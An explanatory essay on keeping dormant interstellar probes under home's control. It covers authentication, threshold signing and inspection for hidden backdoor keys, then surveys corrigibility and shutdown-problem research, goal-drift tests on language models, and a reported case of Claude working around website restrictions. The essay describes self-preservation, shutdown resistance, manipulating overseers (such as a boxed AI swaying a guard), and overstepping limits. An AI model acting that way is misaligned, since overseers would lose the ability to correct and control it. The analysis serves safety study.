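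At 32 bytes each, the secrets for 100 billion seeds would fit on an ordinary hard drive. They are harder to protect than to store, because every seed has to contain its secret. If two seeds shared a secret, a rival who opened one could command the other, so each seed needs a different secret and home has to compute a different tag for each.

Factory seeds fit this scheme badly. Their copies need secrets too, and home can't know secrets that a factory invents after launch. The factory could carry a supply of secrets for its descendants, or check home's message and pass it on with tags of its own. Either way, a rival who captured one early factory could command all its descendants.

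Home must keep its own copies of the one-time codes secret for the whole reflection period. If the chance of theft is 1 per cent per century, it is about 10 per cent over 1,000 years and 63 per cent over 10,000 years. A thief who copies the codes may leave no trace. One-time codes protect against better computers, but they are as exposed to theft as private signing keys.

A seed could require both a signature and a one-time code. A forger would then have to break the mathematics behind the signature and steal the secret code, but if home lost either the signing key or the code, it could no longer send instructions the seed would accept.

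### Sharing the power to sign

The private key is harder to steal if no single person or institution ever holds all of it. In *threshold signing*, n parties each hold a share of the key, and any k of them, but no fewer, can produce a valid signature together. They combine partial signatures without ever assembling the key in one place, and the seed checks the result like any other signature.

The shares work because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and three parties share it, with any two needed to recover it. Home draws the line y = 7 + 4x and gives the parties its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two parties can draw the line and read off its height at x = 0, which is 7. A party on its own has only one point, and lines through that point can have any height at x = 0. Real schemes do the same arithmetic modulo a large prime, and use more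 complicated curves when recovering the secret takes more than two parties.

Sharing also helps against a thief who steals shares one at a time over many years. Every few years the parties can switch to a new line that still has the value 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 9x, and destroy their old shares. The new shares are 16, 25 and 34. A thief who combined the first party's old share, 11, with the second party's new share, 25, would get −3 instead of 7. To succeed, the thief has to steal enough shares between two changes. The same procedure lets an institution that is closing down hand its role to a successor.

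The simple one-time code works with shares too. Each party multiplies the message by its share of a and adds its share of b, and the results combine into the correct tag.

The choice of k is a compromise. Suppose that during the reflection period each party has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of the same hostile faction, and a separate 30 per cent chance of losing its share or dying out without a successor.

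| Signatures needed | Chance that the faction can command the seeds | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 83% |

Requiring three out of five key holders instead of just one reduces both the risk that a faction takes control of the seeds and the risk that they never receive instructions from home. Any stricter rule keeps factions out more reliably, but makes it more likely that the seeds will receive no instructions and have to follow their default rule.

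The low figures for capture depend on the parties failing separately. Christiano worried that home as a whole might be compromised, and shares do not protect against that. A conqueror could seize all five parties, or all five might rely on the same AI system for advice and go wrong together. The seeds would then receive a valid signature and could not tell from it that the people behind it had changed. Shares also do not help if the signature scheme itself is broken, because a forger can then calculate a valid signature without them.

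### Checking someone else's seeds

A seed can use cryptography to verify that an order came from its owner. Cryptography helps much less with Finnveden's problem of verifying what a rival's seeds will do, because the rival might secretly give those seeds a second key.

Inspectors couldn't find the second key by sending test messages, because a hidden trigger 128 bits long, for example, would have more than 10³⁸ possible values. They would have to read the software and take apart the hardware, where a key can look like a table of calibration data. Dismantling a random sample of seeds would probably catch a cheat who rigged only a few. If ten of 1,000 seeds were rigged and inspectors opened 300, they would miss all ten only about 3 per cent of the time. But this assumes that inspectors would recognise a rigged seed when they opened one, and that the owner has no other seeds hidden elsewhere.

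One-time codes make a seed harder to inspect than signatures do. Anyone may see a public key, so the owner's rivals can inspect every part of a seed that relies on signatures. A seed that relies on one-time codes contains secrets, and an inspector who reads them can later forge orders to the seed. If the owner loads the secrets after the inspection, nobody else can be sure what was loaded. The owner might solve this by setting aside a small memory that only the tag-checking circuit can read, but the inspectors would then have to verify the circuit.

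Rivals might do better to build the seeds together. Each could supply one of several control computers, with the machinery wired to start only when enough of them accept the order. Each rival would then mainly need to trust its own computer and the wiring. This might work for a marker or a simple outpost, but a factory seed would have to reproduce every rival's computer in each copy, and no inspector would be there to check.

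Even an honest seed that recognises a genuine order might not carry it out, since that depends on the goals its builders gave it.

### Messages from strangers

Seeds may also pick up messages from aliens. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) argues that there is no certain way to make a complex alien message safe. People could study a simple image on paper, but a long or compressed message needs a computer, and even decompressing it may mean running the senders' code.

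Hippke and Learned imagined a message that contained an AI and offered access to a galactic library. Cautious researchers might run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI could still offer a cure for cancer in exchange for a little more computing power, or try to win over a guard whose daughter was dying. If it had any fixed chance of escaping in each period, it would eventually get out. They nevertheless encouraged people to read such a message because they judged the risk very small and the possible benefit very large.

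A seed can avoid most of this danger by checking the signature before doing anything else. The check treats the message as a string of digits, so the seed doesn't have to unpack or run any part of it. If the check fails, the seed deletes the message. The seed's receiver and checking program still have to handle the raw signal, so they should be simple enough for engineers to examine completely.

The check doesn't show whether a genuine message is safe to run. Hippke and Learned recommended that humanity send only plain text, images and other simple formats into space, never code. Home could similarly restrict its instructions to a small language fixed at launch, in which some dangerous orders can't be expressed. But if home decided after reflection to send minds or new software, the seeds couldn't accept them.

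Reports from seeds could endanger home in the same way. A rival who captured a seed would also have the secrets it uses to authenticate its reports, so the rival could send home a hostile program with a valid tag.

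## Why a waiting seed might act too soon

A seed that can recognise genuine instructions still has to leave the star alone until they arrive. It might start early for any of four reasons.

1. A part breaks, or a factory copies itself wrongly, and machinery that should have stayed off starts running.
2. The AI in charge works exactly as its makers built it and decides that building now serves its goals better than waiting.
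3. A rival approaches, and the seed has to build up its industry or lose the star.
4. No valid message comes within some set time, and the default rule tells the seed to go ahead.

A precaution against one cause of acting too soon can be useless against another. Spare computers help when a part breaks, but if they all run the same AI, they will all make the same decision to build.

### An envelope with nothing in it

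A marker might run on a fixed program, but an outpost or a factory has to deal with surprises for thousands of years without help, so it probably needs an AI that can plan. Such an AI can also find reasons to start early.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom shows where those reasons come from. Someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope and builds an intelligent agent whose only goal is to realise whatever the paper describes. The agent can't read the paper, but it can guess that a person is more likely to have asked for less suffering than for plastic bags over every lake. It acts on its best guesses and tries to learn more. It also has reason to collect energy, materials and computing power, because these would help it realise almost any values the paper could describe.

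Bostrom thought that such an agent would still hold back from turning the Earth into computers. The letter probably says something about human welfare, and killing everyone could make the letter's goal impossible to achieve. This reason for restraint hardly applies at an uninhabited star.

Home also hasn't decided yet what values to send. Suppose a seed thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that home will want industry of some kind and a 1 per cent chance that home will want the system left untouched. If an early start adds 2 per cent to the star's value in the first case and destroys all of it in the second, then on average building early gains 1.98 per cent and loses 1 per cent, so the seed builds. Home might have accepted the same odds, but the plan was supposed to leave that decision to home.

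Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, in simple mathematical models, that most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most possible goals is little help in predicting how any particular agent will behave. The objection is fair when designers have chosen an AI's goal with care, but it is weaker for a seed with an empty envelope, because the seed itself has to average over everything home might write.

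The seed also has reason to influence what home writes. In Bostrom's version, the goal has to refer to the letter's contents at a particular moment. Otherwise the agent could replace them with something easy to satisfy, such as a demand that every whole number have a larger one. Home can't protect its seeds this way, because no letter exists at launch. The forum post *reward function learning the value function* contrasts an agent that looks up what is right on a read-only list with one that can also write on the list, or that asks its programmer. The post warns that designers can easily miss the change from the first kind of agent to the second, and that a powerful agent may find ways to write even on a read-only list. A seed's list has to stay open to changes for the whole reflection period.

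Another post, *cake or death*, describes how such an agent evaluates possible worlds. The agent scores each world by each candidate set of values, and weights each score by the chance that those values are correct in that world. But which values count as correct can depend on what the programmers say, and the agent can affect what they say.

Suppose a seed thinks home is equally likely to ask for a power station worth 10 units or a nature reserve worth 4. If it waits quietly, it expects 7. If it can make home choose the power station, perhaps by leaving an unusual moon out of its reports, it expects 10. It would therefore give up to 3 units to influence the decision. During a 1,000-year reflection period, a seed travelling at 0.99c could reach any star within about 500 light-years and get a report home. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) traces this kind of manipulation to a conflict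 between learning future values and following current ones.

*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a way around the conflict. An agent can treat people's words as evidence about values that don't depend on the words. Tricking people into saying something else would then only spoil the evidence. A seed built like this would have no reason to manipulate the people at home. But it might not need their message either, because after centuries of studying what it knows about them, it could become confident that it knows what they will conclude and act before the message arrives.

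### Paying a seed not to care

An AI is *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though its goals would normally give it reason to resist. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more neutral target than human values as a whole, which suits a civilization that doesn't yet know what its values are.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should do its normal job until someone presses the button, then shut down. It should neither prevent nor cause the press, and any machines it builds should obey the button too. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the more general problem of a switch that changes an AI from one goal to another. For a seed, the first goal would be to stay dormant, and the message from home would switch it to carrying out the instructions.

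Suppose a seed expects 10 units of value if it stays dormant and 4 if the message arrives. It then has reason to turn its antenna away. If the numbers are reversed, it has reason to provoke a message, for instance by alarming home. Armstrong's technique of *utility indifference* adds a correction to the value of receiving the message. In the first case the correction is 6, so the seed expects 10 either way. If the value of dormancy rises to 12, the correction rises to 8. With the correction, the seed will give up nothing to prevent or provoke the message.

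Soares and colleagues found that their version of this technique fails when an agent builds other machines. Suppose a factory seed can save 0.01 units by leaving the receiver out of its copies. If the message comes, copies that can't receive it are worth −1,000, but the correction grows to cancel the loss. The factory expects 10.01 from copies without receivers and 10 from copies with them, so it leaves the receivers out. They proved that such an agent makes this choice however small the saving and however great the harm. They write that Armstrong's version avoids this failure but still makes agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

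An agent of the kind they studied also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Such a seed would have no reason to build a receiver, keep it in repair or save anything for the day the message arrives. It would also try to "manage the news" by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. In their example, an agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 units from watching the toss. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because it ignores the tosses where the button is pressed and counts only those that land heads.

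Shutdown is hard to define. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent halfway through a construction project should stop immediately or spend days taking the structure apart. Dormancy is even harder to define because the seed has to keep repairing itself. Soares and colleagues also warn against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what, since it might use huge resources on checking and rechecking. Similarly, a seed told to stay dormant no matter what could turn an asteroid belt into spare parts and armour.

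### A reason to ask first

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give the machine a positive reason to defer. Their robot wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose a seed is considering building a power station that is worth 10 units if home would approve of it and −10 if home would not. If the seed switches itself off, it gets 0. If it asks first, home allows the station if it is worth 10 and stops it if it is worth −10.

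| Seed's confidence that home would approve | Build now | Ask home |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Asking is always best here, but the advantage shrinks from 4 units to 0.1 as the seed grows more confident. If home can make mistakes, then with these payoffs the seed does better to build without asking once it thinks home is more likely to answer wrongly than the seed is to be wrong about the project. A seed that is 99 per cent confident, for example, does better not to ask a home that errs 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. After 10,000 years alone, a seed may likewise think its owners too unreliable to be given one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human is not fully rational,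 the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

The game also assumes that the answer comes promptly. A seed may have to wait a thousand years, during which its star loses value and home may die out. If the seed thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that no answer will ever come, it does better to build once it is more than 91 per cent confident. If waiting would only lose a millionth of the value, it can wait until it is 99.9999 per cent confident. Designers would therefore want seeds that are very hard to convince and that don't treat home's possible extinction as a reason to hurry.

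A factory that values home's judgement also has reason to build copies with this restraint, because it expects copies that ask home to do better. But the copies will see different things and draw different conclusions, and the first to act will usually be the most overconfident.

Soares and colleagues add that uncertainty helps only if it covers the right question. They imagine an agent that knows it should maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know how. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. A seed would make the same mistake if it was unsure which kind of industry people at home wanted but never questioned whether they wanted any.

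### The trouble with patience

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about agents whose preferences meet some ordinary consistency conditions. The first is that if such an agent prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed, it will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If it prefers the button to be pressed, it will try to get someone to press it.

The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. This gives 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, it can be neutral about at most six of those pairs.

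The third theorem, about patience, is the most worrying for seeds. An agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will also give up 50 facts today to stop a shutdown tomorrow. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice to control its shutdown button. A seed has to be more patient than any machine yet built, and its equivalent of the button is the receiver through which home can restrain or redirect it. An impatient seed wouldn't work either, because it would have little reason to keep its antenna in repair. If it valued the future 1 per cent less for each year of delay, a message due in 1,000 years would be worth about a 23,000th of its full value.

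Designers could train an AI to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. The AI might learn to avoid only the tricks that came up in training, and then use a decoy button, a misleading argument or a new version of itself that ignores the button. Or its dislike might be too weak to resist an opportunity far larger than any in training, such as the one a seed would find when it arrived at an untouched star.

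In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks these arguments fall well short of showing that AI will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. An AI may have several goals, including respect for what people want. A request to stop also changes the situation by warning the AI that something may be badly wrong. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. He also argues that trained systems apply what they learn to new cases, so an AI that won't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. He thinks tests on current AI agents provide too little evidence to settle the matter.

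His points make it less likely that a seed would deliberately disobey. But nobody could warn a seed 1,000 light-years away in time if it started to go wrong, so it has to follow an order it received before launch. Nobody can test a seed over a 10,000-year wait, so the designers would have to trust that its training carries over to a wait that long.

One proposed solution is to make an AI neutral about how long it lasts. As Thorstad describes it, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins efficiently in whatever time they had, while choosing evenly between shorter and longer lives. He objects that such an agent chooses the short life half the time even when the long one would bring far more coins. This neutrality would be unsuitable for a seed, which would have no reason to keep itself running for the next thousand years. It might be better to make the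 seed neutral about when the message arrives.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a shutdown instruction to every action and requires that preferences about actions and preferences about shutdown instructions never affect each other. A seed built on this principle could rate a project highly without counting that as a reason to stop waiting. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem doesn't require an agent's creations to obey the shutdown button, so even a full solution might not cover copies made by a factory.

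### One failure in a billion seeds

Seeds with perfect goals can still break. If each of N seeds independently has a chance p of starting early, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of a billion seeds has a one-in-a-billion chance of acting too soon, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. Reducing that to 1 per cent would require each seed to be about a hundred times more reliable.

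The harm from a seed acting too soon depends on what that seed can do. On average, one of the billion seeds fails. If the damage stays at its own star, home loses a billionth of what it claimed. If the seed is a factory and its copies also fail to wait, they can spread from star to star while the seeds around them stay dormant.

Engineers can make such failures much rarer by giving each seed several computers and letting the majority decide. Suppose each computer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly ordering work to begin during the wait, and the computers fail independently.

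| Computers per seed | Chance that a seed starts early | Chance that at least one of a billion does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | almost certain |
| 3 | 3 in a million | almost certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 99.995% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 3.4% |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10 trillion | 0.013% |

A civilization that can reach other stars could easily add eight extra computers to each seed. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) quotes the theorist Robert Bradbury, who thought that only minds made of pure information could have enough redundancy to cope with the hazards of space.

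A factory can also check each copy by comparing a 256-bit hash of its program with the original's. A random error then has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of going undetected. But the comparison covers only the program, so a worn tool could still produce a faulty switch, and a copy with a broken checking circuit could pass errors on to its descendants.

Flaws that every seed shares are much harder to deal with. If the common design has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a mistake that eventually makes every seed start work, home's expected loss is a thousandth of everything. That is a million times the expected loss from independent one-in-a-billion failures that stay local. Extra computers don't help, because they all run the same faulty program and give the same wrong answer. A deliberate decision to start early would often be a failure of this kind, since identical AIs with similar evidence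 would tend to reach the same conclusion at every star.

Home could use several designs, so that a single mistake would affect only some of the seeds. This works well if each failure stays local, but if any runaway factory could take over the galaxy, more designs would mean more chances of a fatal mistake. Home would do better to put different designs inside each seed and let it build only if they all agreed, although one failed design might then stop the seed from following its real instructions.

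### False alarms

Suppose an outpost that may grow when threatened has a one-in-a-million chance each year of mistaking something harmless for an attack. Over 10,000 years, its chance of a false alarm is about 1 per cent. If real rivals reach only one star in a thousand during that time, about ten in every eleven alarms are false. An AI that already had reasons to build would only need to be a little less strict about what counts as a threat to start building.

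False alarms could also spread, because an outpost that suddenly expands its industry looks like a rival to the outposts around it. If each alarmed outpost alarmed more than one other on average, a single faulty telescope could set off a whole region. The outposts could send one another signed explanations, but neighbours ten light-years apart need 20 years to exchange a question and an answer, while the seed in the earlier example has only 11 months to react to a ship that brakes from 0.99c.

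### When no message comes

A seed that receives no message can't tell whether the civilization that launched it has died out, is still thinking, or is sending a message that a rival is jamming. The seed's own receiver may also have failed. Spacecraft already carry command-loss timers that respond to long silences, and a seed with a deadline would need one that runs for centuries or millennia.

Any deadline may turn out to be too short. Once a century, home could send a signed order to keep waiting. If a seed 1,000 light-years away were set to act after 500 years of silence, its default rule would take effect 1,500 years after home's last transmission. But home would have to keep a transmitter running throughout the reflection period, and a single gap of 500 years would trigger the default rule in every seed with that deadline.

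The surest way to stop seeds acting too soon is to make them wait for instructions, for ever if necessary. If there is a 20 per cent chance that home never sends anything, this rule gives up a fifth of the seeds' expected value. It also encourages a rival to destroy home's transmitter, because seeds without instructions will never become serious competitors. If survivors from home had lost the keys, their own seeds could guard the stars against them.

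If seeds shut down at the deadline instead, survivors or anyone else could take over the stars, and a rival could force the shutdown just by jamming the signal for long enough. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. It argues that this would avoid some dangerous reasons to gather power, and responds to the worry that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. A seed with this goal wouldn't need to manipulate anyone, because it could turn off its receiver and let the deadline pass.

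A seed could also leave the decision to a process on board. *Superintelligence 21* describes a proposal by Christiano to define an AI's values as whatever a particular simulated person would report after thinking with vast computing power and the ability to copy himself. In Bostrom's "Hail Mary" proposal, the AI adopts whatever values other AIs elsewhere in the universe hold. Christiano's proposal might require the seed to build large computers before it knew whether its makers would have wanted them. Either proposal would give people who expected to like the result a reason to block the message from home.

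The last option is a fallback goal based on the best values known at launch. It would make the star useful to someone even if home died out, but it would lock in any moral mistakes of that time.

The choice of rule also affects the debate at home, because it determines what everyone gets if they never agree. If one group values the fallback goal at 6 units and the best available compromise at 5, it will block agreement until the deadline passes. If the seeds instead wait for ever, the group gains nothing by holding out and should accept the compromise. Home could also have a tenth of the seeds follow the fallback goal and the rest wait for ever. Holding out would then bring the group only 0.6 units, and if home died out, a tenth of its stars would still be put to use.

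## What AI agents, spacecraft and distant colonies show

Nobody has built a seed, so the evidence about how one would behave comes from things that partly resemble it. Some spacecraft have resumed operating after years in hibernation. Researchers have tested whether AI agents keep to a goal over long tasks, and historians have a good record of how colonies treated orders from a capital months away.

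### Spacecraft that slept and woke

New Horizons, the NASA craft that flew past Pluto in 2015, has just finished its longest hibernation. Strickland, in *Pluto flyby mission wakes up after long sleep*, reports that the hibernation began on 7 August 2025 and that the craft woke on 23 June 2026, using commands stored in its main computer. It was 9.5 billion kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal took almost nine hours to arrive. *The New Horizons spacecraft has emerged from hibernation after a record period* reports that the hibernation lasted 321 days and that the craft has hibernated 23 times since 2007. The previous record was 273 days.

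The reasons for putting New Horizons into hibernation would apply to a seed too. Hibernation lowers operating costs and rests the instruments, which may then last longer, according to Centauri Dreams' *A ‘Time Variable’ Feature on Pluto?* (2026). In Science News' *New Horizons wakes up to begin Kuiper Belt exploration*, about an earlier hibernation, mission leader Alan Stern says that hibernation also frees staff to plan what comes next.

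New Horizons stayed in limited contact, though, sending a weekly signal to show that it was healthy. Three of its instruments also kept measuring dust and charged particles. NASA's plans were less predictable than the craft's behavior. When the hibernation began, NASA could say only that it might wake New Horizons in late June, because it didn't yet have a final budget for 2026.

Rosetta, a European comet probe, hibernated for longer, with no contact for 957 days. Its orbit took it too far from the Sun for its solar panels to run everything, so in June 2011 controllers shut down nearly everything except the computer and some heaters. On 20 January 2014 a timer ended the hibernation, and Rosetta warmed up its navigation instruments, stopped its slow spin and turned its antenna toward Earth. Its signal came about 18 minutes late because the main computer had unexpectedly restarted at the beginning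 of the wake-up sequence. Rosetta reached its comet that August.

So a machine can shut down most of its systems, keep time, and resume work without help. But a wait of 1,000 years is about 380 times as long as Rosetta's. A seed also won't have a set date to wake, as Rosetta did, so it has to keep a receiver running or switch one on at intervals. If it listens for one day a year, the senders at home have to repeat the message for at least a year to be sure of reaching it.

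A dormant probe doesn't need a running AI. Hein and Baxter's design for an AI probe has 40 tons of computers, 100 tons of radiators and 100 tons of solar cells. According to the blog Centauri Dreams, they expect the AI to be off during the cruise because there is no power source on the way. While it is off, the AI can't reason its way into building anything, but it has to start up at the destination. One reader of the blog worried that it might then find its digital world more interesting than its mission, and that settlers arriving a century later could find most of a continent covered with infrastructure for digital beings.

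### New orders and repairs for the Voyagers

The two Voyager probes, which left Earth in 1977, are the best evidence that people can change a machine long after launch. After Voyager 2 passed Saturn in 1981, engineers reprogrammed it to compress its pictures. It sent the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels instead of the full brightness of each one, which took about 60 per cent fewer bits. That made up for much of the weakening of its radio link by the time it reached Uranus in 1986. The compression ran on a backup computer, so it left the craft with less protection against failure.

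In July 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 a planned series of commands that contained a mistake. The craft turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth and lost contact. A signature check would not have caught the mistake, because the commands were genuine. Controllers used a large dish in Australia to send a correction at high power, and 37 hours later they learned that it had worked. If it had failed, the craft would still have pointed its antenna back at Earth in October, because its program resets its orientation several times a year. A seed could have a similar routine, which would protect it from mistakes in commands sent from home as well as from its own errors.

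Voyager 1 had a harder problem when it began sending unreadable data in November 2023. In March 2024, engineers obtained a copy of the affected computer's memory and found that about 3 per cent of it was corrupted, apparently because one chip had failed. No free space was large enough for the code the chip had held, so they split the code into pieces, stored them in different parts of the memory, and corrected the references between them. They sent the first piece on 18 April and learned two days later that it worked.

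Nobody had planned for this fault, so the repair depended on people who could examine the memory, work out a fix and send it. A signal took 22.5 hours each way. With a seed 1,000 light-years away, even two exchanges would take 4,000 years, and by then the seed might have no working parts left. The Voyagers show that a machine can accept new programs decades after launch, but not that it can keep working without its engineers.

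### What a spacecraft does when no orders come

A *command-loss timer* is a countdown on board a spacecraft. Every valid command resets it. If it reaches zero, the craft is programmed to respond as if something is wrong with its own radio. It runs a stored routine, which may switch to another receiver, try another antenna or turn the craft toward where the Earth should be.

In April 1978, Voyager 2's controllers let a week pass without sending it a command, so a timer on board switched the craft to its backup receiver. The backup turned out to have a fault and could pick up only a very narrow band of frequencies. Some hours later the craft switched back to the main receiver, which failed for good within about half an hour. The controllers then had to wait another week for the timer to select the backup again. Voyager 2 has depended on the faulty receiver ever since, and its controllers have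 to calculate the right frequency for each transmission.

The silence that triggered these events resulted from an oversight on Earth. It did limited harm because the timer could only change how the craft received signals. A similar lapse would be far more serious for a seed that would start settling the star by default.

Voyager's designers treated silence from Earth mainly as a fault to correct. They also gave the craft a backup mission, with stored instructions for making basic observations and sending the results home if it could never receive commands again. The backup mission works because the controllers already knew what they wanted from Voyager. A seed's makers don't yet know what they want from the star, so the closest equivalent would be for the seed to keep guarding the star and sending reports.

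The Voyagers have lasted almost 50 years with very simple computers, but they have had no reason to disobey because they could not work out that a different mission would be better, or build the tools to carry it out. A marker seed might be nearly as simple, but experiments on AI agents are more relevant to outposts and factories.

### Whether AI agents keep to a goal

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four language models as managers of a simulated investment fund. Each model received a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies in the fund, and traded shares over many rounds. News stories and emails pushed it toward a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no instruction to change goals.

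The researchers compared each agent's purchases under pressure with the same model's purchases without it. An agent that put 80 per cent of its money into the right shares without pressure and 60 per cent with pressure would have a drift score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to seek profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to limit emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

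Another version of the test more closely resembles a seed's task. The agent first pursued a temporary goal for up to 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). It then had to detect that this phase was over and return to its main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, although in the hardest tests it kept a few that it should have sold.

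That is a good record, but 240 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 80. At that rate, a seed that faced 100 such changes would have about a 72 per cent chance of failing at least once.

The agents usually drifted more through inaction than action. They were better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones. If people at home asked for a nature reserve, a factory seed with a similar weakness might stop opening new mines but leave the existing ones in place.

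Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one long message repeating a single token, most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instructions explained little of it. When they filled the agent's record with meaningless replies, drift rose with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of what they seem to have been doing, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

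If that explanation is right, a seed whose record consisted mostly of centuries of building nothing would tend to copy that pattern and keep building nothing. This would make it less likely to act before its instructions arrived, but it might also go on waiting after they did.

### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They scored an agent by what it held at each moment, so an agent with all its money invested and a quarter of it in the wrong shares scored 0.25. An agent could return to zero by correcting its mistakes. They also had some models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds, and in a separate test they reversed the goal halfway through.

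| Test | Kept to the right goal | Had trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 30 rounds under pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over from an agent that had drifted | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | The other newer models, to varying degrees |
| Goal reversed after 15 rounds | The GPT and Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning |

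The takeover test matters most for factory seeds. Several models that never drifted on their own went wrong after reading the record of a weaker agent. Some recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell what the earlier agent had bought. A factory that passes its whole history to its copies may also pass on its bad habits. Home could have each copy start from the original orders alone, but the copy would then lose whatever its parent had learned about local dangers.

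The reversal test resembles the arrival of instructions. The researchers changed the goal in the original prompt without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal after just 15 rounds. A seed would receive an explicit message, which should be easier to notice, but it would also have to depart from a much longer history of past behavior.

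Menon and colleagues also gave the agents contradictory orders, one in the system prompt, where an operator sets the rules, and one in a later message from the user. A model's tendency to follow the system prompt was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift. Qwen3-235B did better than most in this test but was still among the models that took on another agent's drift. The senders therefore can't pick a patient AI just by checking that it ranks its orders correctly. In a second setting, where the agents decided the order in which emergency patients should see a doctor, another agent's record had a considerably different effect than in the trading setting.

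They warn that resisting drift can be dangerous, because an agent that holds firmly to a goal may also resist correction. A probe that receives its values after launch has to accept changes to its goals from home and resist them from anyone else.

These experiments were short, and the agents got their goals from a prompt, whereas a seed would probably get its goals from training. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their test on future models because it was already too easy for the best one. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers still have no general criterion for goal drift and that the proposed measures are at an early stage. An agent that plans for itself has to adapt its smaller goals to circumstances, and this is hard to distinguish from drift.

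Another AI might watch for drift as it happens. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising agent trained to detect and correct it. This is difficult because drift builds up from actions that each look reasonable. An outpost might add a spare mirror, then a furnace to make mirrors, then a mine to feed the furnace, and a supervisor that judged each step separately could approve them all.

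### Working around a restriction

Outside simulations, the evidence suggests that AI agents tend to do too much. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took actions they should not have taken on real websites and other systems. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that most of the cases were "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

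A seed's main task is to stop when it reaches its limits. Suppose its orders are to keep a receiver working and to use no more than one small asteroid. After 3,000 years, the asteroid runs out of a metal that the receiver needs. The seed ought to let the receiver degrade, or perhaps use its last reserves to report the problem home. An AI with Claude's habit would be more likely to find a reason why using a second asteroid didn't break the limit.

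The report describes cases that Anthropic found, so it can't show how often a model behaves this way. The company could respond quickly. It began to change its training, and Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Even so, one organisation learned of a July incident only when Anthropic contacted it in October, almost 12 weeks later, although the model, its makers and the people affected were all on Earth.

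### Governing at a distance

Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's point that empires could hold together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. In three months, light travels only a seventeenth of the way to the nearest star. Forethought's plan to put an AI overseer on every probe is a response to this problem, though Forethought adds that nobody knows how quickly control weakens as the delay grows.

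Three months can't be a strict limit. The first British convict fleet took about eight months to reach Australia in 1787 and 1788, and Britain kept the colony. Spain held the Philippines for more than 300 years, although for much of that time letters went by way of Mexico and a reply could take two years. These colonies had reasons to stay loyal, including trade, defence and the careers of their officials, whereas an outpost or factory seed would need nothing from home except its instructions.

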